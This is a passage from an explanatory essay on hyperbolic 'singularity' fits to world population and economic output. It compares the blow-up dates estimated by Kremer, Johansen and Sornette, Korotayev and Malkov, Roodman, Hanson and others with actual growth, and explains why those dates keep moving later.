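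Technology still improves faster as the population gets larger. To keep income constant, population would have to grow at a rate of gN/s, which rises with N. Population only grows that fast if people become slightly richer, so income rises slowly. Eventually the required rate exceeds the highest rate at which population can grow. Population growth can then no longer offset the improvement in technology, and income rises faster. Once income passes y*, further gains reduce population growth, so population stops growing hyperbolically.

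The regression gives 0.524 percentage points of growth for every billion people. With a maximum of about 2% a year, the required rate passes the maximum at about 3.8 billion people, which the world reached in the early 1970s. Growth peaked in the 1960s, so the model gets the timing about right, but this isn't a successful prediction because both numbers come partly from the decades in question.

Kremer describes the simple model as an approximation that works while population adjusts quickly relative to technological change. Technological change keeps accelerating while the speed of adjustment stays roughly the same, so the approximation must fail at a high enough population. He notes that without the demographic transition, his simple equation would give an infinite population in finite time.

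The maximum growth rate is enough to remove the singularity, even without falling fertility. A population that never grows by more than 2% a year can't grow faster than exponentially, so it is finite at every date. Technology is also finite at every date, as long as φ is no more than 1. Falling fertility explains why population growth slowed instead of staying at its maximum.

What happens in the very long run depends on φ and on how many children rich people have:

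- If population growth settles at a positive rate and φ = 1, the growth rate of technology itself grows exponentially. This is superexponential growth, but like the double exponential it never reaches infinity at a finite date.
- If population levels off and φ = 1, technology grows exponentially.
- If population keeps growing at a steady rate and φ is below 1, technology and income can also grow at steady rates.
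- If rich people have too few children to replace themselves, population declines towards zero, whatever the value of φ.

According to Jones, exponential growth in income can't continue if φ is below 1 and the population is constant. Population growth makes up for ideas becoming harder to find. In the era Kremer studied, better technology itself increased the population. Since the demographic transition it no longer does, so a larger research workforce has to come from elsewhere, whether from moving more workers into research or from AI.

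Kremer wrote about 25 years after population growth had peaked, so he knew that his model had to account for the slowdown. He never fitted the full version to data, and claimed only that it was "at least qualitatively consistent" with recent history. The model gives a reason for hyperbolic growth to end, but a reader in 1960 could not have used it to predict when without good estimates of y* and of how quickly income was rising.

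Kremer found little statistical evidence of a break in 1970 when he weighted long intervals more heavily, though an unweighted test did detect one. Only two of his 37 intervals came after that date, and the growth rates in both were within the range of earlier disturbances such as the Black Death. He concluded that the slowdown in population growth was different in kind because it came from rising incomes, while earlier shortfalls had come from wars, epidemics and tyranny.

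## What dates have hyperbolic fits to world output given, and how have they fared?

Hyperbolic fits to world output have given blow-up dates between 1987 and 2073. The dates 1987, 2005 and 2022 have passed, and all three came from data ending in 1973 or 2000. The later dates have not arrived, but they require growth to speed up as the world economy gets larger. World output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and by 3–4% a year in every decade from the 1970s to the 2010s.

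Output was a natural place to look for a hyperbola after population stopped following one, because output per person was still rising. David Roodman, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), also thinks output measures a society's capacity to innovate better than population does. His *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) illustrates the feedback with an economy that uses one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology to produce one unit of output. If it doubles every input except technology, it has in effect built a second copy of itself, so output doubles. If technology doubles too, output quadruples. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises from 2 to 6 and output rises from 4 to 36. The inputs follow the same sequence as in the earlier A² example with yearly rounds.

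### Estimating output in 10,000 BCE

Gross world product is the number of people multiplied by average output per person, and both are uncertain before modern times. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated both. Before 1900, his estimates of world output cover only the years 1, 1000, 1500, 1600, 1700, 1820 and 1870. They are in 1990 dollars, adjusted for differences in prices between countries.

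In 1998 the economist J. Bradford DeLong extended an earlier set of Maddison's figures from 1820 back to one million BCE. He estimated output per person from Kremer's rates of ancient population growth, using the relationship that held between the early 19th century and about the Second World War, when each extra percentage point of population growth went with an extra $1,165 of output per person.

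Roodman objects in his technical paper, *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (2020), that the relationship comes from a period when incomes were escaping their Malthusian limits, but DeLong applied it to a period when those limits held. Maddison's later estimates didn't support this use of it either. They show output per person falling from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, while DeLong's method shows it rising from $404 to $494.

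DeLong also added an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000, to allow for new and better products that ordinary statistics miss. This raises annual growth by about 0.7 percentage points, but only in the last two centuries, so the long-run acceleration looks steeper. Roodman leaves it out because products also improved before 1800, and he can't say by how much.

For his own series, Roodman takes population before 1500 mostly from the atlas that Kremer used. He assumes that output per person was $400, Maddison's figure for bare subsistence, in 10,000 BCE and earlier. He fills the gaps between Maddison's dates up to 1500 by assuming that output per person rose and fell with population. This is probably wrong for the 14th century. Historians think that average income in Europe rose after the Black Death, but in Roodman's series world output per person falls slightly because population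 fell.

From 10,000 BCE to 1500, output in this series doubles about 7.4 times, and population growth accounts for 6.8 of those doublings. Because the early output record mostly reflects population growth, a good hyperbolic fit to it would not independently confirm what Kremer found.

### Johansen and Sornette's 2052

In 2000, Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, physicists at the University of California, Los Angeles, fitted curves to population, output and stock prices. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population* (2001), they claim that all three point to 2052, give or take 10 years, but the date and margin come from the population data.

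They fitted the usual power law plus a constant to population from the year 0 to 1998. The curve blows up in 2078 with an exponent of about -1.9, which corresponds to a feedback exponent ε of about 0.53. Von Foerster and colleagues had found an ε of about 1.01 and a date in 2026. The main difference between the data sets is the 40 years after 1958, in which population growth peaked and then slowed. Growth on a hyperbola can't slow down, so the least-squares fit was less steep and put the blow-up later. Even so, the fitted curve had population growing by 2.4% a year in 1998, when the actual rate was about 1.3%.

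Johansen and Sornette then added waves around the curve that get shorter as the singularity approaches, a pattern they had studied in breaking materials and stock-market crashes. The new formula has seven adjustable constants, and its best fit puts the singularity in 2056. They tested it by adding or removing a few points at either end of the population series. The margin of 10 years is how much the date moved in seven of the eight versions. They excluded the eighth, which stopped in 1970 and whose result differed from the others, although it was the only version that stopped before the slowdown.

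They fixed the date in advance at 2040, 2050 and 2060 instead of estimating it from output, because many different curves fitted almost equally well when the date could vary freely. All three dates fitted DeLong's output series satisfactorily, so the series is compatible with a date around 2050 but doesn't determine one.

The output curves also aren't strictly hyperbolas, because Johansen and Sornette fitted the power law to the logarithm of output, mainly to reduce the effect of inflation. They did the same with stock indices and got an exponent of about -1, which corresponds to the A(log A)² law from earlier and still gives a singularity. Such a fit depends on the unit of measurement, because switching from dollars to billions of dollars subtracts a constant from every logarithm. A pure power law that holds in one unit therefore fails in the other.

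For American stock prices, simple fits gave 2067 and 2068. A more elaborate formula for the Dow Jones index gave 2053, after Johansen and Sornette rejected most candidate fits because some of their other constants seemed implausible. In that formula, the index stays finite in 2053 but its growth rate becomes infinite.

The Dow Jones fit forecast that the index, then at about 11,000, would reach 36,000 to 40,000 in 2018–2020 and 100,000 in 2026. The index first closed above 36,000 in November 2021 and above 40,000 in May 2024. From there, it would have had to rise another 150% by the end of 2026 to meet the last forecast.

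Johansen and Sornette knew that population growth had been slowing since about 1970. They argued that real systems never reach a singularity, because friction and finite size smooth it out. Their example is a coin spinning on a table, which rattles faster and faster until friction abruptly stops it. They took the slowdown as a sign that the transition had begun about 80 years early. They call this gap only 4% of the period studied, but that figure is misleading for the same reason as the 4% in the 1960 paper.

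A smoothed singularity is a reasonable idea, but it means we learn very little from the date. If the theory is compatible with both faster and slower growth before 2052, no growth figure published before then can count against it.

### An economic doomsday on 23 July 2005

Andrey Korotayev and Artemy Malkov avoided the slowdown by ending their data in 1973. *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* fits Maddison's output figures from the year 1 to 1973, with one correction for the year 1000, to the curve

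G = C/(t0 - t)²

where G is world output and C is a constant. The squared denominator means that ε = 0.5. We would get this shape if population and output per person each followed a simple hyperbola with the same blow-up date, since output is their product. Bellina and colleagues also find an exponent of 2 in output data from 700 to 2018.

The best fit puts t0 at 2005.56, or Saturday 23 July 2005. Korotayev and Malkov say the 1960 authors could have announced this date if they had had Maddison's figures. The date had already passed when Korotayev and Malkov wrote, so it was not a forecast. They report an R² of 0.9986 but no margin of error.

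That figure is a poor guide to how reliable the date is. A simple hyperbola, with ε = 1, has an R² of 0.9956 on the same data and blows up in 1987. For population, the simple hyperbola gives 2014 with an R² of 0.9991, and the squared hyperbola gives 2065 with an R² of 0.9963. Fits whose R² differs by less than 0.005 therefore give dates 19 years apart for output and 51 years apart for population.

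The choice of 1973 matters more than the exponent. That year was the last of the long postwar boom, before the first oil crisis. In Maddison's figures, world output grew by 6.7% in 1973, compared with about 6.1% on the squared hyperbola. Output grew by only 2.3% in 1974 and 1.6% in 1975. The curve gave $72 trillion for 1990, when actual output was $27 trillion, and its value for 2000 was about 15 times too high.

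Korotayev and Malkov acknowledge that the hyperbolic era ended, and they have a separate population model that covers its end. Their curve is a fair summary of history up to 1973, but anyone who takes its fit as support for a future singularity has to explain why the data stop there.

### Roodman's simulated histories

Roodman fitted output from 10,000 BCE to 2019, so his data include almost half a century of the slowdown. Without randomness, his equation is

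dY/dt = sY^(1+ε) + δY

Y is world output, s sets the strength of the feedback, and δ, a very small negative number, represents the gradual loss of knowledge and equipment. (He writes B for ε.) He also adds continuous random shocks, using a branch of calculus that economists apply to share prices and interest rates.

He added them partly because history contains plagues, wars and lucky inventions, and their effects last. In a simulated history where someone invents the wheel a thousand years early, output and its growth rate are both higher from then on.

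The data are also very unevenly spaced, with 5,000 years between the first two observations and nine years between the last two. A regression like Kremer's adds one random error to the growth rate in each interval, however long the interval is. This is inconsistent with hyperbolic growth, in which a shock early in a long interval changes all the growth that follows within it. Roodman tested this kind of regression and his own method on simulated histories with a true exponent of 0.552. The regression estimates had a standard deviation of 0.136, compared with 0.05 for his method.

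Roodman also hoped that randomness would make infinity possible rather than inevitable.

In the random version, 1/Y^ε still falls by a nearly constant amount a year on average, as in a plain hyperbola, but shocks push it up and down. It therefore reaches zero, where output blows up, at a different time in each simulated history, which gives a distribution of blow-up dates instead of a single date. The shocks to 1/Y^ε get smaller as it approaches zero, so a history that is close to blowing up rarely avoids it.

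Simulated histories that start from the world output of 10,000 BCE, $1.6 billion, vary widely in when output becomes infinite. In one set of 20, this happens by 3000 BCE in one history and still hasn't happened by the year 5000 in others. The dates are much closer together when the simulations start from the $73.6 trillion of 2019. In the preferred fit, which has ε = 0.55, output becomes infinite by 2047 in half of these histories.

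Roodman's median blow-up date is 2047, with a 95% confidence range of 2031 to 2063. That range reflects uncertainty about the median, so it doesn't mean that 95% of possible histories blow up in those years. With every constant at its best estimate, the formulas in the technical paper put 90% of blow-ups between roughly 2040 and 2059, and uncertainty about the constants widens that range.

Despite the hope of avoiding infinity, the model gives a chance of only about 1 in 10^69, based on output in 2019, that output never becomes infinite. That figure holds only if the equation is right and stays right. It doesn't measure how likely the equation is to fail, which is the main uncertainty about any such forecast.

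Other versions of the fit show weaknesses in the model. With the series starting a million years ago, Roodman's model gives humanity a 98% chance of never taking off, and only one of 99 simulated histories takes off. He suggests that either our ancestors were very lucky or the model leaves out too much, such as the way Malthusian population growth keeps income near subsistence. Fitted to population alone, the model gives a median date of 2175, which reflects the fall in birth rates. Fitted to output per person, it gives 2028, but this fit is poor. More than half of the histories it simulates from 10,000 BCE blow up before 6600 BCE.

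### How surprising was growth after 1970?

Roodman checked the model one observation at a time. For each date, he fitted the equation only to earlier data, simulated many histories forward, and found the percentile at which actual output fell among them. If the model were right, these percentiles would be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one date to the next.

Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile, meaning only one simulated history in 20 had grown as much since 1700. Output in 1870 and 1913 was also above the 90th percentile. Growth during the industrial revolution was therefore faster than a hyperbola fitted to earlier history implies. The four observations from 1990 to 2019 were all at low percentiles.

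When Roodman fitted the equation to the whole record, the readings fell at every step from 1960 to 2019. Recalculating them from the published constants puts 1960 at about the 96th percentile, 1980 at about the 68th and 2019 at about the 23rd. The model allows for large shocks, so none of the recent values is extreme in itself, but their steady decline counts against the model. Roodman reports that a statistical test rejects the assumption that successive readings are unrelated (p = 0.007).

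The next table compares actual growth with the rates the two equations give for the start of each decade. The actual rates come from Roodman's series, which uses Maddison data up to 2010 and International Monetary Fund growth rates after that.

| Period | Population growth (% per year) | Output growth (% per year) | Growth in Roodman's equation | Growth in Korotayev and Malkov's curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
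| 1950–60 | 1.9 | 4.7 | 1.7 | 3.6 |
| 1960–70 | 2.0 | 5.0 | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| 1970–80 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| 1980–90 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 | 7.8 |
| 1990–2000 | 1.4 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 13 |
| 2000–10 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 4.9 | 36 |
| 2010–19 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 6.0 | No value |

Output departed from the equations much as population had from the 1960 formula. It grew faster than either equation predicted during the 1950s and 1960s and slower afterward, but because of the early lead, the slowdown did not show in the level of output for a while. From 1960 to 2019 output rose almost ninefold. With ε = 0.55, that rise should have more than tripled the growth rate, but the growth rate fell by nearly a third.

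About half of that fall comes from slower population growth, and the rest from slower growth in output per person, which was about 3% a year in the 1960s, 1.3% in the 1980s and roughly 2.5% after 2000. Roodman points out that China and other poor countries have been catching up with rich ones, which raises world output but can't continue once they have caught up. The recovery after 2000 is therefore weak evidence of a new acceleration.

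World output shrank by about 3% in 2020, during the pandemic, on the International Monetary Fund's measure. It grew by more than 6% in 2021 and by between 3% and 4% a year from 2022 to 2025. By 2025 it was about 20% larger than in 2019, compared with more than 50% larger on the median path in Roodman's model. Under the model, there is roughly a one-in-five chance of growth this slow or slower over six years, so these years alone add only a little to the evidence against it.

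### Why the end of the series decides so much

The table below lists the fits to output that estimated a date. An estimate should fall within one standard error of the true value about two times out of three.

| Data | ε | Blow-up date | Standard error (years) | Years from the end of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maddison, 1–1973, simple hyperbola | 1 | 1987 | None given | 14 |
| Maddison, 1–1973, squared hyperbola | 0.5 | 2005 | None given | 32 |
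| DeLong, 10,000 BCE–2000 | 0.52 | 2022 | None given | 22 |
| Roodman, 10,000 BCE–2000 | 0.60 | 2031 | None given | 31 |
| Roodman, one million BCE–2019, one point per decade after 1950 | 0.63 | 2041 | 7 | 22 |
| Roodman, 10,000 BCE–2019, one point per decade after 1950 (preferred) | 0.55 | 2047 | 8 | 28 |
| Roodman, one million BCE–2019, every year after 1950 | 0.52 | 2060 | 9 | 41 |
| Roodman, 10,000 BCE–2019, every year after 1950 | 0.43 | 2073 | 14 | 54 |

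The fit to Roodman's preferred series puts the singularity in 2031 if the data end in 2000 and in 2047 if they end in 2019. The additional 19 years of data made the predicted date 16 years later, so it was only about three years closer in 2019 than it had been in 2000.

The predicted date keeps moving later when someone repeatedly fits a hyperbola to an economy that grows at a steady rate. As we saw at the start, the wait until a blow-up is 1/(ε × growth rate). If ε is 0.5 and growth stays at 4% a year, the wait is 50 years whenever we calculate it, so the date moves back by a year every year. If output really followed a hyperbola, its growth rate would rise and the date would stay fixed.

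Errors in the ancient figures matter far less. Roodman gave each estimate a margin of error, from 100% in 10,000 BCE to 25% in 1700 and 1% in 2000, and gave the least certain observations about a third of the weight of modern ones. He then scaled the whole series down and up by those margins, which changed the oldest figures by a factor of 2.7. The median date moved only to 2050 when he scaled the series down and to 2043 when he scaled it up.

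By contrast, including every year after 1950 instead of one year per decade moved the projected date from 2047 to 2073. Roodman prefers the sparser data because annual figures contain business cycles, in which a fast year tends to precede a slow one, and these could bias the estimate of ε downwards. That reason is sensible, but he also notes that if the model were correct, the spacing of the observations shouldn't need any adjustment. The 26-year gap shows how poorly one equation describes both the long run and the period since 1950.

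The preferred fit can give a date as early as 2047 because its expected growth depends only on the level of output, not on how fast output has been growing. The recent slow decades slightly lower the estimate of ε, but the model otherwise treats them as bad luck and does not project them forward. At 2019's level of output, it predicts growth of about 7% a year, starting immediately, while actual growth that year was 2.9%. Keeping ε at 0.55 but starting from the 2010s average of 3.6% moves the blow-up to about 2070.

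A slowdown could be just bad luck. In Roodman's series, world output didn't grow between the years 200 and 500, and fell during the 14th century. Observers in 500 or 1400 could have concluded that the acceleration was over, and they would have been wrong. Roodman allows that recent steady growth may be a similar pause, lasting a century or so, but says it is hard to know.

He also argues that steady growth is the harder kind to explain. In a model where output feeds back into every input, including technology, growth almost always speeds up without limit or dies away. The economist Robert Solow's standard growth model avoids this by assuming that technology and the workforce grow at constant rates for reasons outside the model. On this view, economists who expect steady growth have assumed it in their models rather than derived it.

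The demographic transition undercuts much of this argument. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, notes that output per person in the leading economies has grown at a constant rate for about 150 years, even though world output accelerated over the last 10,000 years. He thinks the same theory of growth explains both facts once it accounts for the transition. Kremer's feedback loop depends on more output leading to more people, and the transition broke that link. The slowdowns of the Middle Ages left it intact, so growth could speed up again when conditions improved. The cause of the present slowdown gets stronger as people get richer, so a model that treats the slowdown as a run of bad luck will tend to give dates that are too early.

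Roodman doesn't expect infinite output in 2047 either. He lists things the equation ignores, such as the time innovations take to spread, the limited supply of energy, and people's ability to change how much they invest. In one simulation he added natural resources that economic activity uses up. The economy took off about a thousand years earlier than it did without them, because resources accumulated slowly at first. Output then collapsed to zero as the economy exhausted them. He concludes that the economy's long-run path is unstable and could lead to a boom, most plausibly through AI, or to a collapse.

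The path of world output since 1960 therefore counts against all the dates still ahead, though not equally. A blow-up in 2031 would require growth of more than 30% a year in 2026, so that date has in practice failed. On the curve that blows up in 2047, growth passes 10% a year in about 2029. Roodman's simplest version of that curve reaches $500 trillion in 2037, which would require output to grow by about 16% a year for 12 years from its 2025 level. A date of 2073 is harder to reject, because with ε = 0.43 it requires growth of only about 5% a year in 2026, a rate the world economy last averaged over a whole decade in the 1960s.

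## Can historical data tell a hyperbola from other growth curves?

Historical data can rule out a constant growth rate over the last 10,000 years, but they can't show whether growth accelerated smoothly, as on a hyperbola, or in a few large jumps. Even if we assume a hyperbola, the data allow a wide range of blow-up dates, because a later date with a different exponent can fit much of the record about as well as an earlier one.

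### Trading the date against the exponent

The blow-up date lies beyond the last observation, so researchers have to infer it from the shape of the curve so far. In the notation of the 1960 paper, N = K/(t0 - t)^k, where k is 1/ε, and the growth rate is k/(t0 - t). A population of 3 billion that was growing by 1.5% a year in 1960 could be on a curve with k = 1 that blows up 67 years later, or on one with k = 2 that blows up 133 years later.

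These two curves separate slowly going back from 1960. The second is 3% lower than the first in 1930, 10% lower in 1900 and 30% lower in 1800. By the year 1 they differ by a factor of eight. The oldest estimates are therefore the most useful for telling the curves apart, but they are also the least reliable, and they help only if the same law held the whole time.

Once the data include the slowdown after 1960, no hyperbola fits closely, and the data constrain the choice of curve less. *End of the world in 2026?* suggests that a hyperbola with k = 1.17 and a blow-up around 2100 also fits the population record reasonably well. That judgement was made by eye and is generous, because on such a curve the population would have grown by about 0.8% a year in 1960, less than half the real rate.

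Johansen and Sornette found the same trade-off. When they moved the assumed singularity date for population from 2030 to 2050, the curve fitted recent data better and early data worse. For stock indices, later singularity dates were associated with larger fitted exponents.

The data also can't exclude a ceiling that is still far away. *Verhulst correction to Doomsday model* multiplies the growth rate in the 1960 equation by 1 - (N/M)^μ, where M is the largest population the world can support and μ sets how late the ceiling takes effect. Several combinations of constants fit the population record, and none of them produces a blow-up date. With μ = 2, a population at a tenth of its ceiling grows 1% more slowly than it would without one (1.485% a year instead of 1.5%, for example), a difference too small to detect in any historical record.

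### Charts that need a date and charts that don't

Taking logarithms of the hyperbola gives

log N = log K - k log(t0 - t)

A hyperbola becomes a straight line with slope -k if we plot log N against the logarithm of the time remaining until t0, but we have to choose t0 before we can draw the horizontal axis. The economist Robin Hanson drew such a chart in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), using 2050 as the end date, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and colleagues also chose a date first, because fitting all three constants at once, as they described doing, would have been hard with a slide rule.

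Plotting the growth rate against the size of the quantity avoids the problem. On logarithmic scales, growth at a rate of cN^ε is a straight line with slope ε that doesn't depend on the date. An exponential is a flat line, and a series of faster and faster exponentials looks like a staircase. However, the plotted growth rates are noisy because each is calculated from the difference between two uncertain estimates.

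The research group AI Impacts charted DeLong's output figures this way in *Historical economic growth trends*, using doubling times instead of growth rates. The slope corresponds to an ε of between 0.5 and 0.75. Growth rates vary by a factor of about 100,000, so a constant growth rate can't describe the data. It is much harder to tell from noisy data whether the growth rate rose continuously or in steps.

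### Hanson's sequence of growth modes

Hanson thinks the economy has gone through a few long eras of exponential growth, each far faster than the last. He used 54 estimates of world output, mostly DeLong's, covering two million years, and fitted them in two ways.

His first version adds four exponentials together. The slowest term is the largest at the start, and each faster one takes over once it has grown big enough. His second version uses only three exponentials and combines them with a formula that economists call constant elasticity of substitution, or CES:

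(x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x is the old mode of growth and y is the new one. With a = 1 this is an ordinary sum. A larger a makes the switch between them more sudden.

| Mode | Doubling time (sum) | Largest from (sum) | Doubling time (CES) | Largest from (CES) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BC | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BC | 909 years | 4856 BC |
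| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | – | – |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The unnamed mode doesn't match any familiar era. Hanson thinks the model needs it only to make the transition from farming to industry slow enough to fit the data. The CES version produces the same slow transition by setting a to 0.094, compared with 2.4 for the transition from hunting to farming. He suggests this is because farming and hunting competed for land and labour, whereas farming and industry helped each other.

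Hanson reports an average error of 1.8% for the sum of exponentials and 1.7% for the CES version. The best hyperbola had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. The lower errors are not decisive, because his models are much more flexible. Each has eight adjustable constants (a size and a growth rate for every exponential, plus two values of a in the CES version), while a hyperbola has at most three. The fit for the hunting era also rests on only two prehistoric population estimates and the figure for 10,000 BC.

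The sum is also strange if taken literally. Roodman points out that the growth behind every later revolution would already have existed among our ape-like ancestors, at a level too small to notice. With a doubling time of 15 years, the industrial term would have to halve more than 130,000 times going back to two million BC. Hanson offers a more sensible reading, in which a new mode is impossible until the economy reaches a certain size, or a larger economy has more chances to discover one.

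Growth in Hanson's series of exponential eras still accelerates at roughly the rate of a hyperbola. In the CES version, output doubled about 8.9 times in the hunting era, and then the doubling time halved 7.9 times. Output doubled another 7.6 times in the farming era, and then the doubling time halved 7.2 times. The feedback exponent, ε, is the number of these halvings per doubling of output, so both steps give an ε of about 0.9. If the steps continued forever, the eras would shorten fast enough for output to reach infinity at a finite date. Hanson considers an endless series unreasonable, but he does ask when the next step might come.

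### What each account predicts next

Hanson assumed that the current era would last as many doublings as an earlier one, and that the next speed-up would be similar in size to an earlier one. Each past era therefore gives one estimate of when the next speed-up will come and of the doubling time after it.

| Account | Adjustable constants | Growth in the mid-2020s | What comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
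| Hanson's best hyperbola | At most 3 | No value | Infinite output in 2004 |
| Roodman's hyperbola with random shocks | 4 | At least 7% a year, and rising | Infinite output, with a median date of 2047 |
| Sum of four exponentials | 8 | About 4.6% a year, and steady | A doubling time of between 18 days and 4 years, starting between 2032 and 2162 (a further sample date, 1963, has passed) |
| CES combination of three exponentials | 8 | About 5.7% a year, and rising slowly | A doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, starting between 2067 and 2120 (two further sample dates, 1976 and 1996, have passed) |

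The growth rates for Hanson's models can be calculated from his published constants. His data include DeLong's allowance for new products, so we should add about 0.7 percentage points to ordinary growth figures to make them comparable. With this adjustment, world output grew by about 4.5% a year from 2000 to 2019 and a little under 4% a year from 2019 to 2025. The plain sum has done fairly well so far, but the CES version, which Hanson prefers, has predicted too much growth.

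Decades of steady growth are evidence against a smooth hyperbola, which requires growth to be speeding up now. They are weaker evidence against Hanson's next growth mode, which would give almost no warning. In his illustration, the new mode raises a growth rate of 4% to only about 4.2% in 2041, but by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. Hanson restates the forecast in a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, where the whole change takes less than five years. He also proposes checking the theory against the past, though he concedes that data on the early eras are poor.

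Growth between jumps needn't be exponential either. Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that total factor productivity rises by a constant amount each year instead of a constant percentage, and that the amount increased around 1650, 1830 and 1930. *Is Growth Additive?* (Callum Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that professional forecasts also follow this pattern. (Callum Jones is not the Charles Jones who criticised models like Kremer's.) In the general equation, constant gains mean ε = -1, so productivity growth would slow in percentage terms until the next jump. This evidence covers only productivity, and total output also depends on labour and capital.

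### Did growth accelerate before the industrial revolution?

A single jump in the growth rate can look like hyperbolic growth. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher on AI governance, gives the example of a population that doesn't grow until 1700 and then grows by 2% a year. Growth is zero when the population is small and fast when it is large, so a regression on the whole record finds a positive exponent. Garfinkel concludes in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that Kremer's regression can't distinguish a long acceleration from a one-off change around the industrial revolution.

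He therefore looked at the earlier data separately. He began with population estimates from 10,000 BC and refitted the exponent as he added later ones. The exponent wasn't significantly above zero until the data reached about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from roughly -0.2 to 0.5, which includes 0, the value for exponential growth, but excludes Kremer's value of 1. When he gave more weight to longer intervals, the exponent was significantly positive for most of the period, but mainly because of the single interval from 10,000 to 5000 BC.

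Garfinkel doesn't rely heavily on these results, because he considers many of the ancient figures close to guesses. He traced Kremer's estimates for 10,000 to 400 BC to one speculative paragraph in a book. As an alternative, he looked at studies that infer population from how many bones, charcoal deposits and other remains archaeologists have dated to each period. Most of their graphs show a short surge, which the researchers often link to intensive farming, and in many the population then levels off or falls. But he read the graphs without analysing the data behind them, and he saw about a one-in-three chance that they provide almost no evidence about the dispute.

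The AI researcher Paul Christiano, who defended continuous acceleration in the comments on the post, accepted the criticism of the data. The case for acceleration between 10,000 BC and 1500 depends heavily on the estimated population in the year 1. With Kremer's figures, growth averaged 0.038% a year before that date and 0.061% from then until 1500. If the population in the year 1 was one and a half times as large, the averages become 0.042% and 0.034%, which means growth slowed.

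Christiano thought this removed only one piece of the evidence. Growth was still faster after 10,000 BC than before it, and it sped up more or less continuously after 1500, where the data are best. Three clean exponentials fit the period after 1500 badly, even though they have extra constants to adjust. He also suspected that separate revolutions seem plausible mainly because people are used to telling history that way.

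Garfinkel replied that the years after 1500 don't help much, because a shift from one growth rate to another over a few centuries would also look like continuous acceleration. Potatoes, maize and other crops from the Americas also boosted population in that period. He favours a jump partly for reasons outside the growth data. Britain industrialised first, although China had something like 30 times as many people and was similarly advanced, which is hard to explain with a theory in which more people mean faster progress. Pre-industrial economies also relied on plants and animals for nearly all their energy. Christiano thought a lag of a few centuries between Britain and China was within the normal noise of a model like Roodman's.

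In the same discussion, Roodman objected that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether ε equals 1, even though any value above zero gives a singularity. Roodman's own estimate of ε for output is 0.55, near the top of Garfinkel's interval. Garfinkel agreed that ε > 0 was the more important claim. Roodman also wanted the rival theories to include a model of how their errors should behave. Any curve fits if we call every discrepancy noise, but a wrong curve usually leaves long runs of errors in the same direction. His own model also has trouble by this standard, and he found it quite plausible that growth accelerates in episodes, which may all be over.

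Garfinkel seems right that the early data can't establish a hyperbola, but they can't establish a jump either. An interval from -0.2 to 0.5 includes both no feedback and enough feedback to produce a singularity. *A note on historical economic growth*, which defends the acceleration story, calls the fit "reasonable (though ambiguous)". Garfinkel thought that if growth has jumped twice before, the odds of at least one more jump are above 50%. His critique therefore weakens the case for any particular singularity date far more than the case that growth could speed up again.

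### A comic fit with a serious lesson

*The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday* (Pedersen, February 2026), a deliberately absurd forecast, shows how a fitting procedure can create a singularity date by itself. It fits a hyperbola of the form k/(t0 - t) + c to each of five series about AI: scores on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam), the amount of text a dollar buys from a model, the time between major model releases, the share of code written with an AI assistant, and the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour. Each series has its own k and c, but all five share the same t0, the date of the singularity.

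The best-fitting shared date was always infinitely far away. When t0 is very distant, the part of the hyperbola that covers the data is almost straight, so if a straight line fits a series best, a later t0 will always fit better. A computer can only search up to some limit, so it returns that limit as the best date. With a limit of 2100, the estimated date of the singularity would be 2100.

Pedersen then searched for a date separately for each series and accepted one only if the fit got worse on both sides of it. Only the count of papers about emergence had such a date, a Tuesday in 2034, and the other four series had none. After a reader found mistakes in three of the exam scores, Pedersen corrected them and got the same date to the millisecond, because those scores did not affect it. Removing the count of papers moved the date back to the edge of the search range.

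The data don't quite support even Pedersen's joke that machines are improving steadily while people get excited about them at an accelerating rate. Exam scores can't go above 100%, the code series has only two points, and the prices are on a logarithmic scale, where a straight line means exponential growth. Choosing the one series out of five that produces a date also makes it more likely that the date is due to chance.

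But the procedure could return no date, and it did so four times. A curve with an assumed shrink rate always gives a date. If a forecaster assumes that every doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the blow-up comes after T0/0.1, and the data can only change T0. Even a record in which every doubling had taken the same time would produce a date. To make a no-date result possible, the forecaster has to estimate the shrink rate α from the data and allow it to be zero or negative.

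A free fit can be wrong even when it gives a date. Garfinkel's example of a single jump would pass Pedersen's first test, because the growth rate did rise with size.

### Refitting as the data get longer

A true hyperbola has a fixed blow-up date, so we can test a hyperbolic curve by fitting it to data up to an early date, then refitting it with later cut-offs. If the estimated blow-up date keeps moving in one direction by more than its margin of error, a hyperbola is probably the wrong curve.

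This test can detect a single jump in the growth rate. Suppose that growth rises from 0.05% a year to 2% and stays there. An observer estimates ε by comparing the growth rate and size before the jump with today's.

| Years since the jump | Increase in size since the jump | Estimated ε | Years left until blow-up | Blow-up date (years after the jump) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.7-fold | 3.7 | 14 | 64 |
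| 100 | 7.4-fold | 1.8 | 27 | 127 |
| 200 | 55-fold | 0.9 | 54 | 254 |

The first observer expects growth to become infinite within 14 years. By the time of the second fit, that date has passed, and the new predicted date is further away than the first was when it was predicted.

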